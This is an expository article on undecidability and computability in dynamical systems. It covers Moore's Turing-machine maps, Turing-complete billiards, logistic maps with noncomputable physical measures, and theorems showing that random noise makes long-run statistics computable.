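# Noise, finite precision and undecidability in dynamical systems

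## Exact systems that can compute anything, and why their future can be undecidable

A dynamical system is a set of possible states together with a rule that gives the next state from the present one. The states might be the positions and velocities of the planets, the sizes of two animal populations, or the contents of a computer's memory. Applying the rule repeatedly from a starting state produces a trajectory, or orbit. Some dynamical systems with very simple rules can carry out any computation that a computer can, and no general method can answer certain questions about their distant future. The proofs assume exact states and exact rules, which neither a physical system nor a computer simulation has. Researchers in dynamics, probability and computer science have therefore asked whether this limit still holds under random noise, small errors and rounding, and how much computation prediction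 takes when it doesn't.

### Turing machines and the halting problem

The standard mathematical model of a computer is the Turing machine, which Alan Turing defined in 1936. It consists of an endless tape of cells with a symbol in each, a head that stands over one cell, and a finite number of internal states. For each combination of internal state and symbol under the head, a finite table of instructions fixes the symbol to write, the next internal state, and a move of one cell to the left or right. The machine stops when it reaches a halting state. Rojas and Yampolsky (2026) note in *The computational capacity of the Logistic family* that this awkward device can do whatever a Python program can, with only a linear increase in computing resources. A universal Turing machine can simulate every other Turing machine from a description on its tape, much as a Python interpreter runs any Python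 program. The tape, internal state and head position together determine what comes next, so a Turing machine is a dynamical system. Any other dynamical system that can simulate a universal machine is also called universal, or Turing-complete.

The halting problem is to find one algorithm that takes any program and any input and determines, in finite time, whether the program halts on that input. Turing proved that no such algorithm exists. If one did, call it H, we could use it to build a program D that takes the text of any program p and uses H to determine whether p halts when given its own text as input. D then runs forever if p would halt, and halts if p would run forever. Given its own text, D would halt if and only if it runs forever, which is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

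A yes-or-no question about infinitely many cases is undecidable when no single algorithm answers every case correctly. The halting problem is undecidable in this sense, but each individual program either halts or does not, and for a great many programs a proof shows which. Anyone who runs a halting program for long enough will also see it halt. But a program still running after a billion steps may never halt, and no algorithm can confirm this in every case where it is true.

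### A tape in the digits of two numbers

Moore (1990), in *Unpredictability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems*, encodes a Turing machine in the motion of one point in a square. A real number has infinitely many digits, so it can hold half of an infinite tape. Moore writes the tape as a two-sided sequence with a dot in the middle, inserts the machine's internal state next to the dot, and treats the digits on either side as the point's two coordinates. He uses binary digits, but decimal digits make the construction easier to follow.

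Take a machine with tape symbols 0 (which also serves as the blank) and 1, and with internal states 7, 8 and 9, where 9 means halt. Let the number R hold the internal state in its first decimal place, then the symbol under the head, then the symbols to the right of it. Let L hold the symbols to the left of the head, nearest first. Suppose the tape carries the four symbols 0 1 0 1, with the head over the first and the machine in state 7. Then R = 0.70101 and L = 0. Three of the machine's instructions are:

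- in state 7 over a 0, write 1, move right and go to state 8;
- in state 8 over a 1, write 0, move left and go to state 7;
- in state 7 over a 1, write 1, move right and go to state 9.

| Steps taken | Tape (head over the bold symbol) | State | L | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **0** 1 0 1 | 7 | 0 | 0.70101 |
| 1 | 1 **1** 0 1 | 8 | 0.1 | 0.8101 |
| 2 | **1** 0 0 1 | 7 | 0 | 0.71001 |
| 3 | 1 **0** 0 1 | 9 | 0.1 | 0.9001 |

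Plain arithmetic performs each step. The first instruction applies to the points with R from 0.70 up to 0.71, and it sends them to

R′ = 0.8 + 10(R − 0.70), L′ = 0.1 + L/10.

The map takes a strip of the square one unit wide and a hundredth high, stretches it tenfold vertically, squeezes it tenfold horizontally and slides it to a new place, where it forms a small square with sides of a tenth. A move to the left does the reverse, and takes the nearest digit of L, d, back into R. The second instruction is therefore R′ = 0.7 + d/100 + (R − 0.81)/10 and L′ = 10L − d. The whole machine becomes a finite set of rectangles, each with its own stretch and slide. Moore showed that every machine of this type corresponds to such a piecewise linear map, and that one can smooth over the jumps between the rectangles.

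The fourth symbol of the tape is in the fifth decimal place of R, so changing it from 1 to 0 moves the point by 0.00001. Symbol n is at a scale of 10 to the power −(n+1), so the fiftieth is at 10⁻⁵¹. In another number base, the scale would still shrink exponentially with n. A computation may use any amount of tape, so no fixed number of digits is enough for all computations.

The machine halts when the point enters the strip where R is at least 0.9. If the same construction is applied to a universal machine, the result is one fixed map of the square for which no algorithm can determine, for every starting point, whether the orbit ever enters the halting region. The starting points have short, exact coordinates like those in the table, so the undecidability does not come from ignorance of the initial state. Moore used Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's result to nearly every question about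 what programs do, to show that it is also undecidable whether a point is periodic and whether the set of halting points is infinite or dense.

Idealized physical systems can do the same. González-Prieto, Miranda and Peralta-Salas (2025), in *Universality in computable dynamical systems*, describe a steady flow of an ideal fluid through a curved three-dimensional space in which a drifting particle's successive returns to a disc reproduce the steps of a Turing machine. Miranda and Ramos (2025) needed only a single ball on a flat table with fixed walls in *Two-Dimensional Billiards Are Turing Complete*, published in PNAS in 2026. They shaped the table so that the ball's path is periodic exactly when the machine halts.

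Miranda and Ramos require the system to reproduce the computation step by step, and a program to be able to write out the exact coordinates of every encoded state in finite time. These requirements rule out two ways of cheating. One could first find out which inputs make a machine halt and then build walls that send the balls encoding exactly those inputs into a pocket. Predicting the ball would be as hard as the halting problem, yet the table would compute nothing. One could also code each state of the machine as a list of all its future states, so that the dynamics only move along the list.

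### Three questions about the long run

*Noise vs computational intractability in dynamics* (Braverman, Grigo and Rojas, 2018) distinguishes three questions about what a system eventually does: whether it ever reaches a given state or region, which regions it visits infinitely often, and whether it settles into a steady statistical pattern and, if so, with what frequencies.

Suppose a system has six states. A leads to B and B back to A; C leads to D, D to E and E back to C; and F leads to A. If the system starts in F, it never reaches D. It visits A and B forever and spends half its time in each. In a system this small, we can see by inspection which states it reaches, which it keeps visiting, and how much of its time it spends in each. In Moore's maps, whether the system ever reaches a given set of states is undecidable. Moore also found that one can compute the average shift of the tape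 over any finite time, but not its long-run behaviour.

An invariant measure is a probability distribution over states that the dynamics leaves unchanged. If a state is drawn from this distribution, the state one step later has the same distribution. In the example, probability 1/2 on each of A and B is invariant. So is 1/3 on each of C, D and E, and so is any mixture that gives weight p to the first distribution and 1 − p to the second. No invariant measure gives F any weight, because nothing leads to F. An ergodic measure is an invariant measure that is not a mixture of other invariant measures. The two unmixed distributions are the ergodic measures in the example. Ergodic measures are usually the ones of interest, because each describes what a single long trajectory can look like.

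A measure is computable if some program can approximate its probabilities to any requested accuracy. Both ergodic measures here are computable, but a mixture of them may not be. For example, if we number all programs, we can define a weight p whose nth decimal digit is 1 if program n halts and 0 if it does not. The mixture with weight p is an invariant measure of a six-state system, but no program can approximate p to arbitrary accuracy, because doing so would solve the halting problem. This mixture is noncomputable only because of the odd choice of p, which is one reason to ask about the computability of ergodic measures instead. In some less trivial systems, every invariant measure is noncomputable.

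### Why this is different from chaos

Chaos is the more familiar obstacle to prediction. The rule "multiply by ten and drop the whole part" turns 0.31415… into 0.1415… and then 0.415…. An error in the starting value grows tenfold at every step, so a forecast t steps ahead needs about t correct digits of the starting value. Given those digits, the forecast is simple, because the leading digit after t steps is digit t + 1 of the starting value. Long-run questions are easy too, since the periodic points are the repeating decimals, which can all be listed. Moore makes this point with the horseshoe map, a standard model of chaos that also amounts to shifting a sequence of digits, and he calls such a system chaotic but not complex.

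Undecidability prevents prediction even when the starting value is known exactly. Starr (2026) quotes Eva Miranda in *A Single Ball on a Billiard Table Can Theoretically Perform Any Computation*: "Chaos imposes a barrier of precision; undecidability imposes a logical barrier." In an example from Braverman and colleagues, weather forecasters may not know whether it will rain on Wednesday but can still give a reasonable distribution of temperatures for a date next year. In a system that can simulate a Turing machine, this kind of statistical forecast may also fail.

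Undecidability and chaos do not always occur together. In Moore's maps, nearby points typically separate more slowly than exponentially, because the tape shifts back and forth, which partly cancels the stretching. In *Topological entropy of Turing complete dynamics*, Bruera, Cardona, Miranda and colleagues (2024) studied the link using topological entropy, a standard measure of chaos that gives the growth rate of the number of distinguishable orbits. Most universal machines in the literature have positive entropy, but universal machines with zero entropy exist.

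Within a particular family of systems, the connection can be tighter. Rojas and Yampolsky took the logistic maps, x → ax(1−x) with a between 0 and 4, followed the orbit of x = 1/2, and recorded a 0 or a 1 for each point depending on which half of the interval it fell in. An input counts as accepted if the word that encodes it appears somewhere in that record. For some special values of a, this makes the map Turing-complete, and all those values lie in the chaotic range. But they have total length zero. For almost every a, including values whose orbits never settle into a cycle, an algorithm with access to a can decide acceptance in polynomial time. Many chaotic maps in this family therefore have no undecidability, and universality requires an exact value of a.

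### Finite memory, PSPACE and irreducibility

Undecidability needs something infinite, such as an endless tape or infinitely many digits. A system with M bits of memory has only 2^M possible states, so after at most that many steps it has either halted or returned to an earlier state. Some physicists conclude that the theorems matter little in practice. In *‘Next-Level’ Chaos Traces the True Limit of Predictability* (Quanta Magazine, 2025), David Wolpert of the Santa Fe Institute says that the results are very profound and have no implications for humans. Moore, however, finds it solipsistic to dismiss infinite problems because life is finite. Others point out that oceanographers treat the sea as a continuous fluid, since nobody can track every molecule.

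The finite argument is correct, but it leaves out how much time and memory the check needs. A system with 300 bits has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, more than the usual estimates for the number of atoms in the observable universe. Checking whether a system with M bits halts still takes little memory. A computer needs M bits to simulate the system and about M more to count its steps, and it can stop once the count passes 2^M, because by then the system must have repeated a state. This is typical of problems in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input, however long it takes. No known algorithm solves the hardest of them in polynomial time. PSPACE is a natural class to compare noisy systems with, because noise limits how much information a system can retain. In *Dynamics and computation*, Braverman argues that a Turing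 machine with memory polynomial in M can analyse any system that reliably keeps M bits, though perhaps only in exponential time.

Computational irreducibility, an idea of the physicist Stephen Wolfram, also concerns how much computation a prediction takes. It is the claim that the future of certain systems can be found only by simulating them step by step, and it has since entered arguments about whether anyone can predict networks of AI systems. Moore applied the term to his own maps, noting that one can jump ahead to step t with the shift map but can do no better than run a universal map.

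Irreducibility and undecidability are easy to confuse. The state of a machine after a million steps is never undecidable, because simulating a million steps will produce it. Irreducibility means that no method can produce it with much less computation. For universal systems, the time hierarchy theorem supports this idea by showing that some problems a machine can solve in a given time have no substantially faster solution. The theorem rules out a shortcut that works for every input, but a particular trajectory may still have one. For example, a universal machine running a program that counts to a million and stops is entirely predictable. Calling a particular system irreducible in the behaviour being studied therefore requires evidence beyond its universality.

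### Three kinds of imperfection

All of these constructions depend on very fine detail. In the billiard of Miranda and Ramos, the intervals that separate a 0 from a 1 in tape cell k have length 3 to the power −(3k+2). If the segment that encodes the tape were a metre long, the intervals for cell 10 would be about a third of the width of a proton. For a long time it was unclear how imprecision affects such machines. In *A Survey on Continuous Time Computations*, Bournez and Campagnolo (2009) still largely agreed with a 1997 assessment that its effects were far from understood.

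Part of the difficulty is that "imprecision" can mean random noise, worst-case error or rounding, and each involves different mathematics. Random noise moves the state by a chance amount at every step. In the version that Braverman and colleagues use, the system goes from x to f(x) and then to a random point within a distance ε of f(x), where ε is the noise level. Worst-case error has the same bound ε but no probabilities. Any displacement up to that size may occur, and the question is what the least favourable sequence of displacements could cause. Rounding is deterministic. It replaces each exact result with the nearest number on a fixed finite list, so the same value always produces the same error.

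In R = 0.70101, the final 1 is the fourth symbol of the tape. Random noise spread evenly over a range of 0.00001 up or down turns that 1 into a 0 about half the time. A worst-case error of the same size can turn it into a 0 whenever that does the most harm. Rounding to four decimal places gives 0.7010 and erases the symbol every time. Smaller errors can still change symbols, only later, because each move to the right multiplies an error in R by ten. An error in the twelfth decimal place reaches the symbol under the head after ten such moves.

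Under random noise, whether a state is ever reached becomes a question about probabilities, and frequencies are the natural thing to compute. With worst-case errors, it remains a yes-or-no question about whether some sequence of small errors leads to that state. Rounding both coordinates to four decimal places leaves 10⁸ possible points, so every orbit repeats within 10⁸ steps and simulation can answer any long-run question about the rounded system, but not about the exact one. For example, under the rule "multiply by ten and drop the whole part", the fraction 1/7 cycles forever through six values, but its rounded value, 0.1429, goes to 0.429, 0.29, 0.9 and then 0, where it stays.

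## Systems whose long-run statistics no program can compute

Chaos makes single trajectories hard to predict, but long-run averages usually remain predictable. If a number between 0 and 1 is repeatedly multiplied by ten and its whole part dropped, then for almost every starting value, the trajectory spends a tenth of its time in each tenth of the interval. This follows from Birkhoff's ergodic theorem, which states that if an invariant measure is ergodic, then for almost every starting point drawn from it, the fraction of time the trajectory spends in a region converges to the probability of that region. Predicting averages therefore only requires computing the right invariant measure.

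### When a program can find the measure

A map moves distributions as well as points, and an invariant measure is a distribution that the map leaves unchanged. Galatolo, Hoyrup and Rojas (2009), in *Dynamics and abstract computability*, used this fact to build a general method for locating invariant measures. A program covers the set of candidate distributions with finitely many small patches and discards every patch that provably doesn't overlap its image under the map. If the set contains exactly one invariant measure, the remaining patches close in on that measure as the program uses smaller patches.

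Most maps have many invariant measures, though. Under the multiply-by-ten rule, every repeating decimal gives one. The program therefore has to narrow its search, for example to distributions whose density stays below a fixed bound. This excludes distributions concentrated on a few points. *Dynamical systems, simulation, abstract computation* (Galatolo, Hoyrup and Rojas, 2011) shows how to compute such a bound for piecewise expanding maps, which pull nearby points apart everywhere except at a few breaks, from a program for the map and its derivative.

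### A limit that depends on programs still running

Galatolo and colleagues also found computable maps for which no such method can work. Their simplest example uses a number τ that a program can approach from below but cannot compute. We can get one by running all programs in parallel and adding 2⁻ⁿ to a total whenever program n halts. The total rises towards τ, but no program can tell how far it still has to rise. Let τ₁, τ₂, τ₃ and so on be the total after each round, and define

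T(x) = ½ max(x, τ₁) + ¼ max(x, τ₂) + ⅛ max(x, τ₃) + …

T is computable because the later terms contribute very little. It moves every point below τ upwards and leaves all other points fixed. Every orbit that starts below τ therefore converges to τ, and its long-run statistics are given by the measure that assigns probability 1 to τ. A program that could compute this measure could compute τ.

Suppose program 1 halts in the first round and program 2 in the second, so that τ₁ = 0.5 and the later totals are 0.75. An orbit that starts at 0.6 goes to 0.675 and then 0.7125, and its distance from 0.75 halves at every step. Now suppose program 3 halts in round 50 and raises the total to 0.875. This changes T by at most 2⁻⁵², so the orbit keeps rising towards 0.875, but so slowly that it seems to settle at 0.75. It needs about 390 trillion steps to cover half the distance from 0.75 to 0.875.

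This map still has some computable invariant measures, such as probability 1 on the fixed point x = 1. Every computable map of an interval into itself has a computable fixed point, so Galatolo and colleagues used a circle instead to build a map with no computable invariant measures. They start from a closed set K that contains no computable number, although a program can list the intervals that make up the rest of the circle. Such sets exist because a program can cover all the computable numbers with intervals of total length below 1. Once program n has printed enough digits of a number, the covering program adds an interval of length 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ around that number.

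The map fixes every point of K and pushes all other points forward, towards the next point of K. Those other points never return to where they started, so any invariant measure must lie entirely on K. A program that could compute such a measure could also compute a point of K, by choosing an interval with positive probability, then a smaller one inside it, and so on. Since K has no computable points, the map has no computable invariant measure. The map is not chaotic, because every orbit converges to a fixed point.

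### Physical measures of the quadratic map

Maps designed for the purpose may not be the only ones whose long-run statistics are uncomputable. The quadratic map ax(1−x), also called the logistic map, leaves much less room for such design because its only adjustable part is the number a.

A physical measure is an invariant measure that matches the long-run frequencies of orbits from a set of starting points of positive length, so a randomly chosen start has some chance of following it. A quadratic map has at most one physical measure, and if one exists, almost every start between 0 and 1 follows it. For a = 2, orbits converge to 1/2, so the physical measure puts probability 1 there. For a = 3.2, they end up alternating between about 0.513 and 0.799, and each gets probability 1/2. For a = 4, the motion is chaotic, but the physical measure has a known exact density, 1/(π√(x(1−x))). A typical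 orbit spends about 20% of its time below 0.1.

### Choosing the parameter in stages

A chaotic quadratic map has infinitely many unstable cycles. An orbit that lands close to one follows it for a while and then drifts off. If its distance from the cycle grows tenfold on every circuit, an orbit that lands 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ away stays close for about a thousand circuits. Johnson in 1987, and Hofbauer and Keller in 1990, used this to design the statistics of a map. By adjusting ever later digits of the parameter a, they could make the orbit of x = 1/2 return closer and closer to a chosen cycle, so that it spent nearly all its time there. The orbit can also be made to alternate between several cycles, spending any desired share of its time near each. Almost every other starting point then has the same statistics as the orbit of x = 1/2.

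Rojas and Yampolsky (2019), in *How to Lose at Monte Carlo*, use these shares to make every possible program fail, one after another. They number the cycles and give cycles 2n−1 and 2n a combined weight of 2⁻ⁿ. Program n can read any finite number of digits of a before it estimates the weight of cycle 2n−1, so the later digits can still be changed after it answers. If its estimate is more than half of 2⁻ⁿ, they choose later digits that make the true weight 0; otherwise they choose digits that make it 2⁻ⁿ. Their changes in later rounds are too small to make the program's estimate accurate.

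This proof, which they presented at the STOC conference in 2020, yields uncountably many bad values of a but no way to compute one. The game needs a list of exactly those programs that always answer, and no program can produce that list. Rojas and Yampolsky (2025), in *Ulam Meets Turing*, closed this gap by letting Turing machines fix the weights:

| Turing machine | Weight | Cycle that gets it if the machine never halts | Cycle that gets it if the machine halts |
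|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 5 | 6 |
| n | 2⁻ⁿ | 2n−1 | 2n |

The construction begins as if no machine ever halts. It finds a small interval of values of a for which, after some number of steps, orbits from most starting points show weights of roughly 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on for the odd-numbered cycles. Meanwhile, it runs all the machines in parallel. When machine 3 halts, the construction moves the weight 1/8 from cycle 5 to cycle 6 by picking a new interval inside the old one, at most half as long, where orbits show the new weights after some larger number of steps. Because each interval is at most half as long as the last, the intervals close in on a single value of a, which a program can compute to any accuracy. For example, 67 stages give 20 decimal places.

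No program can compute the physical measure for this a, because such a program could be used to solve the halting problem. To find out whether machine 3 halts, we would compute better and better upper bounds on the weights of cycles 5 and 6 until one of the bounds fell below 1/8. The machine halts if that bound is for cycle 5, and otherwise it runs forever.

Each cycle has a computable ergodic measure, and only the mixture of these measures is noncomputable. In the quadratic map, this mixture gives the long-run statistics of almost every trajectory. The six-state system discussed earlier also had a noncomputable mixture, but none of its trajectories had those statistics.

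### What goes wrong in a Monte Carlo simulation

The Monte Carlo method, which Stanislaw Ulam and John von Neumann pioneered in 1946, runs a system from many random starting points and averages the results. Rojas and Yampolsky write that it "fails spectacularly" for their maps, even though each map has a single physical measure that describes the long-run behavior from almost every starting point.

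With exact arithmetic the averages would still converge to the right values, but no program can work out when to stop. If a program could compute, for every accuracy, a run length sufficient for most starting points, it could carry out those runs with enough digits and so compute the measure. For example, if machine 3 halts only at a very late stage, an eighth of the weight moves from one cycle to another long after the averages seemed to have settled.

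Avigad, Gerhardy and Towsner (2007), in *Local stability of ergodic averages*, proved that a program can bound the rate of convergence whenever the system and its invariant measure are computable and the measure is ergodic. They also found computable but non-ergodic systems for which no computable bound exists. The algorithm for the ergodic case requires a description of the measure as input, so it is of limited help to someone running a simulation to discover an unknown measure.

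Other long-run properties of the same maps can be computed. Rojas and Yampolsky point out that the attractor of a quadratic map, the set that typical orbits approach, is always computable, though for some values of a it takes arbitrarily long. *On the computability properties of topological entropy* (2019) shows that a program can compute the map's topological entropy from a. Entropy varies continuously with a, so changing a late digit of a barely affects it, whereas the same change can move an eighth of the physical measure.

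### Simulating a computer and hiding answers in a parameter

Braverman distinguishes systems that can simulate any computation from problems into which someone has carefully built a function that is hard to compute. Moore's maps can simulate any computation, and the starting point determines which program runs. In the quadratic maps of *Ulam Meets Turing*, almost every starting point leads to the same statistics, and the digits of the parameter *a* encode the hard function.

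Braverman's example is the Julia set of the map z² + c on the complex numbers, which is the boundary between the starting points that escape to infinity and those that do not. For some computable values of c, no program can draw this boundary to arbitrary accuracy. The construction encodes a hard function in c at infinitely many scales, and a tiny change in c destroys most of the encoding. Braverman therefore expects noise to remove this kind of noncomputability, while for systems that simulate computers, whether noise does so depends on the system.

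The Turing-complete logistic maps that Rojas and Yampolsky described in November 2026 are harder to classify. To construct one, they use a program to list the members of a set as hard to decide as the halting problem, and write the list as a sequence of 0s and 1s. They then choose a so that the orbit of 1/2, recorded by which half of the interval it visits, encodes that sequence, with 010 for each 0 and 110 for each 1. The resulting record is as hard to decide as the halting problem, which is their test for Turing-completeness. But the map only decodes a list that another program has already produced and that is stored in a, so in Braverman's terms it seems closer to a woven-in function than to Moore's maps.

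### How rare the bad parameters are

A quadratic map is called regular if it has an attracting cycle, and stochastic if its orbits spread over one or more intervals with a probability density. As *Computable conditions for the occurrence of non-uniform hyperbolicity* recounts, each kind occupies a positive length of the parameter range, and together they cover almost all of it. (The proven lower bound for the stochastic kind is 10⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰.) The maps with noncomputable physical measures are neither regular nor stochastic, since those measures are concentrated on unstable cycles. Their parameters therefore form a set of length zero, and a randomly chosen a has probability zero of giving such a map.

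The almost-every-parameter theorem of Rojas and Yampolsky uses the same division. For a regular map, the orbit of 1/2 settles into a cycle and its record of 0s and 1s eventually repeats, so one can easily check which words appear in it.

For a stochastic map, the record never repeats. A symbol is uncertain when the orbit passes so close to 1/2 that rounding could put it on the wrong side. But for almost every stochastic a, the orbit comes within 1/t² of 1/2 at only finitely many steps t. Errors grow at most fourfold per step, so about 2N binary digits are enough to read N symbols. A thousand symbols require roughly 2,020 digits, plus a constant that depends on a.

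The program must still determine whether a given word appears anywhere in an endless record. The orbit comes arbitrarily close to every point of its intervals, so a word appears if and only if some small range of starting points would produce it. For a word of m symbols, the program can test this by comparing the word and its endings with the beginning of the record, which takes about m² symbol comparisons.

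The algorithm in the theorem and its running time may depend on a, so the theorem does not provide one fast program for all typical maps. It also covers only which words occur, not how often they occur. Rojas and Yampolsky leave open how much time it typically takes to compute the physical measure. "Almost every" refers to values of a chosen at random, so the theorem guarantees nothing about values chosen deliberately.

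The proof that Turing-complete logistic maps must be chaotic rules out maps with zero topological entropy. For such a map, either the orbit of 1/2 approaches a cycle whose length is a power of two, or a equals the Feigenbaum parameter. In the second case, the record begins 10111010 and is generated by starting with 1 and repeatedly replacing each 1 with 10 and each 0 with 11. In both cases a program can decide which words appear in the record, so the map is not Turing-complete.

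### Computable equilibrium states

Logistic maps must be chaotic to be universal, but stronger chaos often makes statistics easier to compute. In *Computable Thermodynamic Formalism*, Binder, He and colleagues (2025) state the general principle that the more a system expands, the more tractable its typical behaviour becomes. They studied systems that expand unevenly, because uniformly expanding systems were already well understood.

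Programs can compute some equilibrium states, which are invariant measures that maximize entropy plus the average of a chosen function, called the potential. If the potential is zero, the equilibrium state is the measure of maximal entropy. One theorem applies when the equilibrium state is unique, entropy cannot suddenly drop when a sequence of invariant measures converges to a limit, and a program can approximate the maximum value of entropy plus the average potential. It covers a class of rational maps of the sphere, with any sufficiently smooth computable potential. A second theorem drops the condition on entropy and uses the factor by which the map locally stretches the measure.

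One example is a sphere made by gluing two equilateral triangles together along their edges. The angle bisectors cut each triangle into six, and the map stretches each of the twelve small triangles over one of the two large ones. The map's measure of maximal entropy gives every small triangle probability 1/12, and every triangle of the next subdivision 1/72.

These results are consistent with those of Rojas and Yampolsky, because an equilibrium state need not be a physical measure. It can describe how the map's cycles are distributed, or how the points that eventually map to a given point are distributed, when typical forward orbits behave quite differently. For z² + c, the measure of maximal entropy is computable from c even when the Julia set on which it lies is not. A change of coordinates turns the quadratic map ax(1−x) into z² + c, so even when no program can compute the physical measure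 of ax(1−x), the same formula applied to complex numbers has a computable measure of maximal entropy.

No one knows how common noncomputable statistics are beyond one dimension. Galatolo and colleagues wrote in 2011 that the examples seemed rather rare, and asked whether small changes in the dynamics would destroy them. Rojas and Yampolsky expect that such examples may become common in families with more dimensions and parameters. They cite work by Berger and Bochi suggesting that this may already happen for quadratic maps of the plane.

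## How random noise makes long-run statistics computable

In a paper first presented in 2012, Braverman and colleagues proved that random noise makes otherwise noncomputable long-run statistics computable at almost every noise level. Noise makes a system's next state harder to predict, but it also weakens the influence of the starting state and of very fine details in the rule.

### A three-state example

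Suppose a system has states 1, 2 and 3. State 1 leads to 2, state 2 leads to 3, and state 3 leads to itself, so without noise every trajectory ends in state 3. With noise, there is a probability of 0.1 at each step that the next state is instead chosen uniformly at random from all three.

Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the long-run probabilities of states 1, 2 and 3. Only a random draw can lead to state 1, so p₁ = 0.1/3 ≈ 0.033. State 2 follows either a random draw or an ordinary step from state 1, so p₂ = 0.1/3 + 0.9p₁ ≈ 0.063. The probabilities sum to 1, so p₃ ≈ 0.903.

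If two copies of the system start in different states but receive the same random draws, the first draw puts them in the same state, and they stay together from then on. The chance of no draw in t steps is 0.9 to the power t, so the influence of the starting state shrinks to at most that fraction after t steps, which is below 0.1% after 66 steps. The influence can shrink faster. Here the rule itself takes every state to 3 within two steps, so after two steps the probabilities are exactly the long-run ones. If state 3 led back to 1 instead, the rule would never bring the copies together, and the influence would shrink by a factor of exactly 0.9 per step.

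The same reasoning bounds the error caused by an inexact rule. If our transition probabilities are off by a small amount η at each step, the errors add up to at most η + 0.9η + 0.81η + …, or 10η, because each step shrinks the earlier errors by at least 10%. A program can therefore use an approximate rule and still compute a bound on the error in its answer.

Without noise, the effects of an error may not fade. In the map T described earlier, a change of at most 2⁻⁵² in the rule moved the point where orbits settle from 0.75 to 0.875. If we add noise spread evenly between −0.001 and 0.001, a shift of 2⁻⁵² changes the distribution of the next state by only about 10⁻¹³. If the influence of the starting state also shrinks by at least a millionth of its value at each step, the long-run probabilities change by no more than about 10⁻⁷.

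### Three theorems and their assumptions

Braverman and colleagues proved three theorems about noisy systems. All three assume that the state space is compact (a closed and bounded part of finite-dimensional space) and that a program can compute the map f to any accuracy, which implies that f is continuous.

| Theorem | Noise | Further assumptions | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Uniform within distance ε of f(x) | None | For almost every ε, all ergodic measures are computable |
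| B | Uniform within distance ε of f(x) | There is only one invariant measure, and f is computable in polynomial time | Accuracy α takes time polynomial in 1/α |
| C | Gaussian around f(x) | A program can integrate f, combined with polynomials, in polynomial time | Accuracy δ, finer than the noise, takes time polynomial in the number of digits |

In Theorem A, the noise need not be uniform, but it must have a computable probability density. This excludes noise that takes only a few values. Noise that always added exactly 0.01 or −0.01, for example, would leave every digit of f(x) after the second decimal place unchanged. Theorem C does not need to assume a single invariant measure, because Gaussian noise can move the state anywhere in one step, which guarantees that there is only one. The time bounds in Theorems B and C hold for a fixed system and a fixed noise level, and their constants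 can be very large.

### Why noise leaves only finitely many ergodic measures

Without noise, a quadratic map can have infinitely many ergodic measures, one for each of its cycles. With noise, the state can land anywhere within ε of f(x), so every ergodic measure occupies a region at least that large. Regions of different ergodic measures do not overlap, so a bounded space has room for only finitely many. On a circle of circumference 1 with ε = 0.01, each region covers an arc of length at least 0.02, so there can be at most 50 ergodic measures.

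More noise can merge regions but cannot create new ones, because each region at a higher noise level contains at least one region from any lower level. The number of ergodic measures therefore never rises as the noise level ε grows, so it can drop at only countably many values of ε. At every other value, slightly more noise would leave the number unchanged, so each region is surrounded by a zone where trajectories start outside the region but end up with the same statistics as those inside.

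The proof uses this separation to build an algorithm. The algorithm covers the space with small patches and draws two kinds of arrows between them. A solid arrow from one patch to another means that noise can carry every point of the first to every point of the second in one step. A dotted arrow means that noise might carry some point of the first to some point of the second. By following solid arrows, the algorithm finds separate clusters of patches in which each patch can reach all the others. The region of every ergodic measure contains at least one cluster.

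The program then follows the dotted arrows out of each cluster. If the territories it reaches from different clusters do not overlap, each territory contains exactly one ergodic measure. If they do overlap, the program starts again with smaller patches. This process always ends, because of the room around the regions, unless ε is one of the exceptional values. The program can then find each territory's invariant measure with the search method of Galatolo and colleagues.

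### Noise levels where the search never ends

A map with two attracting points shows what happens at an exceptional value. On the interval from 0 to 1, let points up to 3/8 move halfway towards 1/4, and let points from 5/8 upwards move halfway towards 3/4. Points in between move away from 1/2, multiplying their distance from it by 1.5. To get from the left half to the right, a point must pass 3/8, where the map moves it back by 1/16.

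If ε is less than 1/16, the noise is too weak to overcome this pull, and there are two ergodic measures, one on each side. If ε is slightly more than 1/16, every trajectory eventually crosses in both directions, and there is only one ergodic measure. At exactly 1/16 there are still two, but some dotted arrows lead past the barrier however small the patches are, so the program keeps refining the patches forever.

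No other program could count the ergodic measures correctly for every ε. A program that reads ε digit by digit has to answer after finitely many digits, and numbers on both sides of 1/16 match 1/16 to that many digits. Theorem A therefore does not provide a single procedure that works for all noise levels. Both measures at ε = 1/16 are still computable, because anyone who knows about the barrier can run the search on each side separately.

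The theorem holds for almost every ε, but a value of ε chosen at random is noncomputable with probability 1, so the program must receive its digits from outside. Rojas and Yampolsky use the same convention for the parameter of the logistic map, so that a noncomputable parameter cannot serve as a hidden source of information. The exceptional values of ε are countable, but because the numbers that anyone can write down are also countable, the theorem alone does not guarantee anything about a particular value such as ε = 0.01. It would still take a coincidence like the one at 1/16 to make that value exceptional.

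Theorem A also gives no bound on the running time, and Braverman and colleagues call the search extremely wasteful. It covers ergodic measures but not their mixtures, so mixing the two measures above with a noncomputable weight still gives a noncomputable measure. It applies only to random noise, not to worst-case errors.

### From a search to a table

We could solve the three-state example directly because its transition probabilities fit in a small table. The algorithm in Theorem B approximates a continuous system with such a table. It divides the space into small cubes and computes where f sends the centre of each. It then gives equal probability to every cube that lies safely within the noise range of that point. It leaves out cubes near the edge of the range, so each row of the table adds up to slightly less than 1, and the shortfall shrinks as the cubes get smaller. The table's leading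 eigenvector approximates the invariant measure. This eigenvector is a list of probabilities that one step leaves unchanged apart from a small overall loss.

To bound the error, Braverman and colleagues show that with some fixed probability β, the next state comes from a distribution that does not depend on the present state. The random draws in the three-state example had this property, with β equal to 0.1. A noisy system can alternate forever between two separate regions, in which case no single step has the property. They therefore average the behaviour over 1 to N steps, which leaves the invariant measure unchanged. The influence of the starting state is then multiplied by 1 − β each round.

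With this method, each additional decimal digit of accuracy multiplies the number of cubes, and the running time grows exponentially with the number of digits.

The algorithm in Theorem C avoids this growth because Gaussian noise is smooth. After one noisy step, the probability density is as smooth as the noise, however irregular it was before. The algorithm can therefore keep a fixed set of cells, whose size depends on the noise, and describe the density on each cell by a Taylor series. If every term is at most half the previous one, ten more terms per cell make the result about a thousand times more accurate. The table of coefficients then grows only in proportion to the number of digits of accuracy. Braverman and colleagues conclude that below the noise scale, the simple structure of the noise governs the system's behaviour, even when the map is hard to analyse on larger scales.

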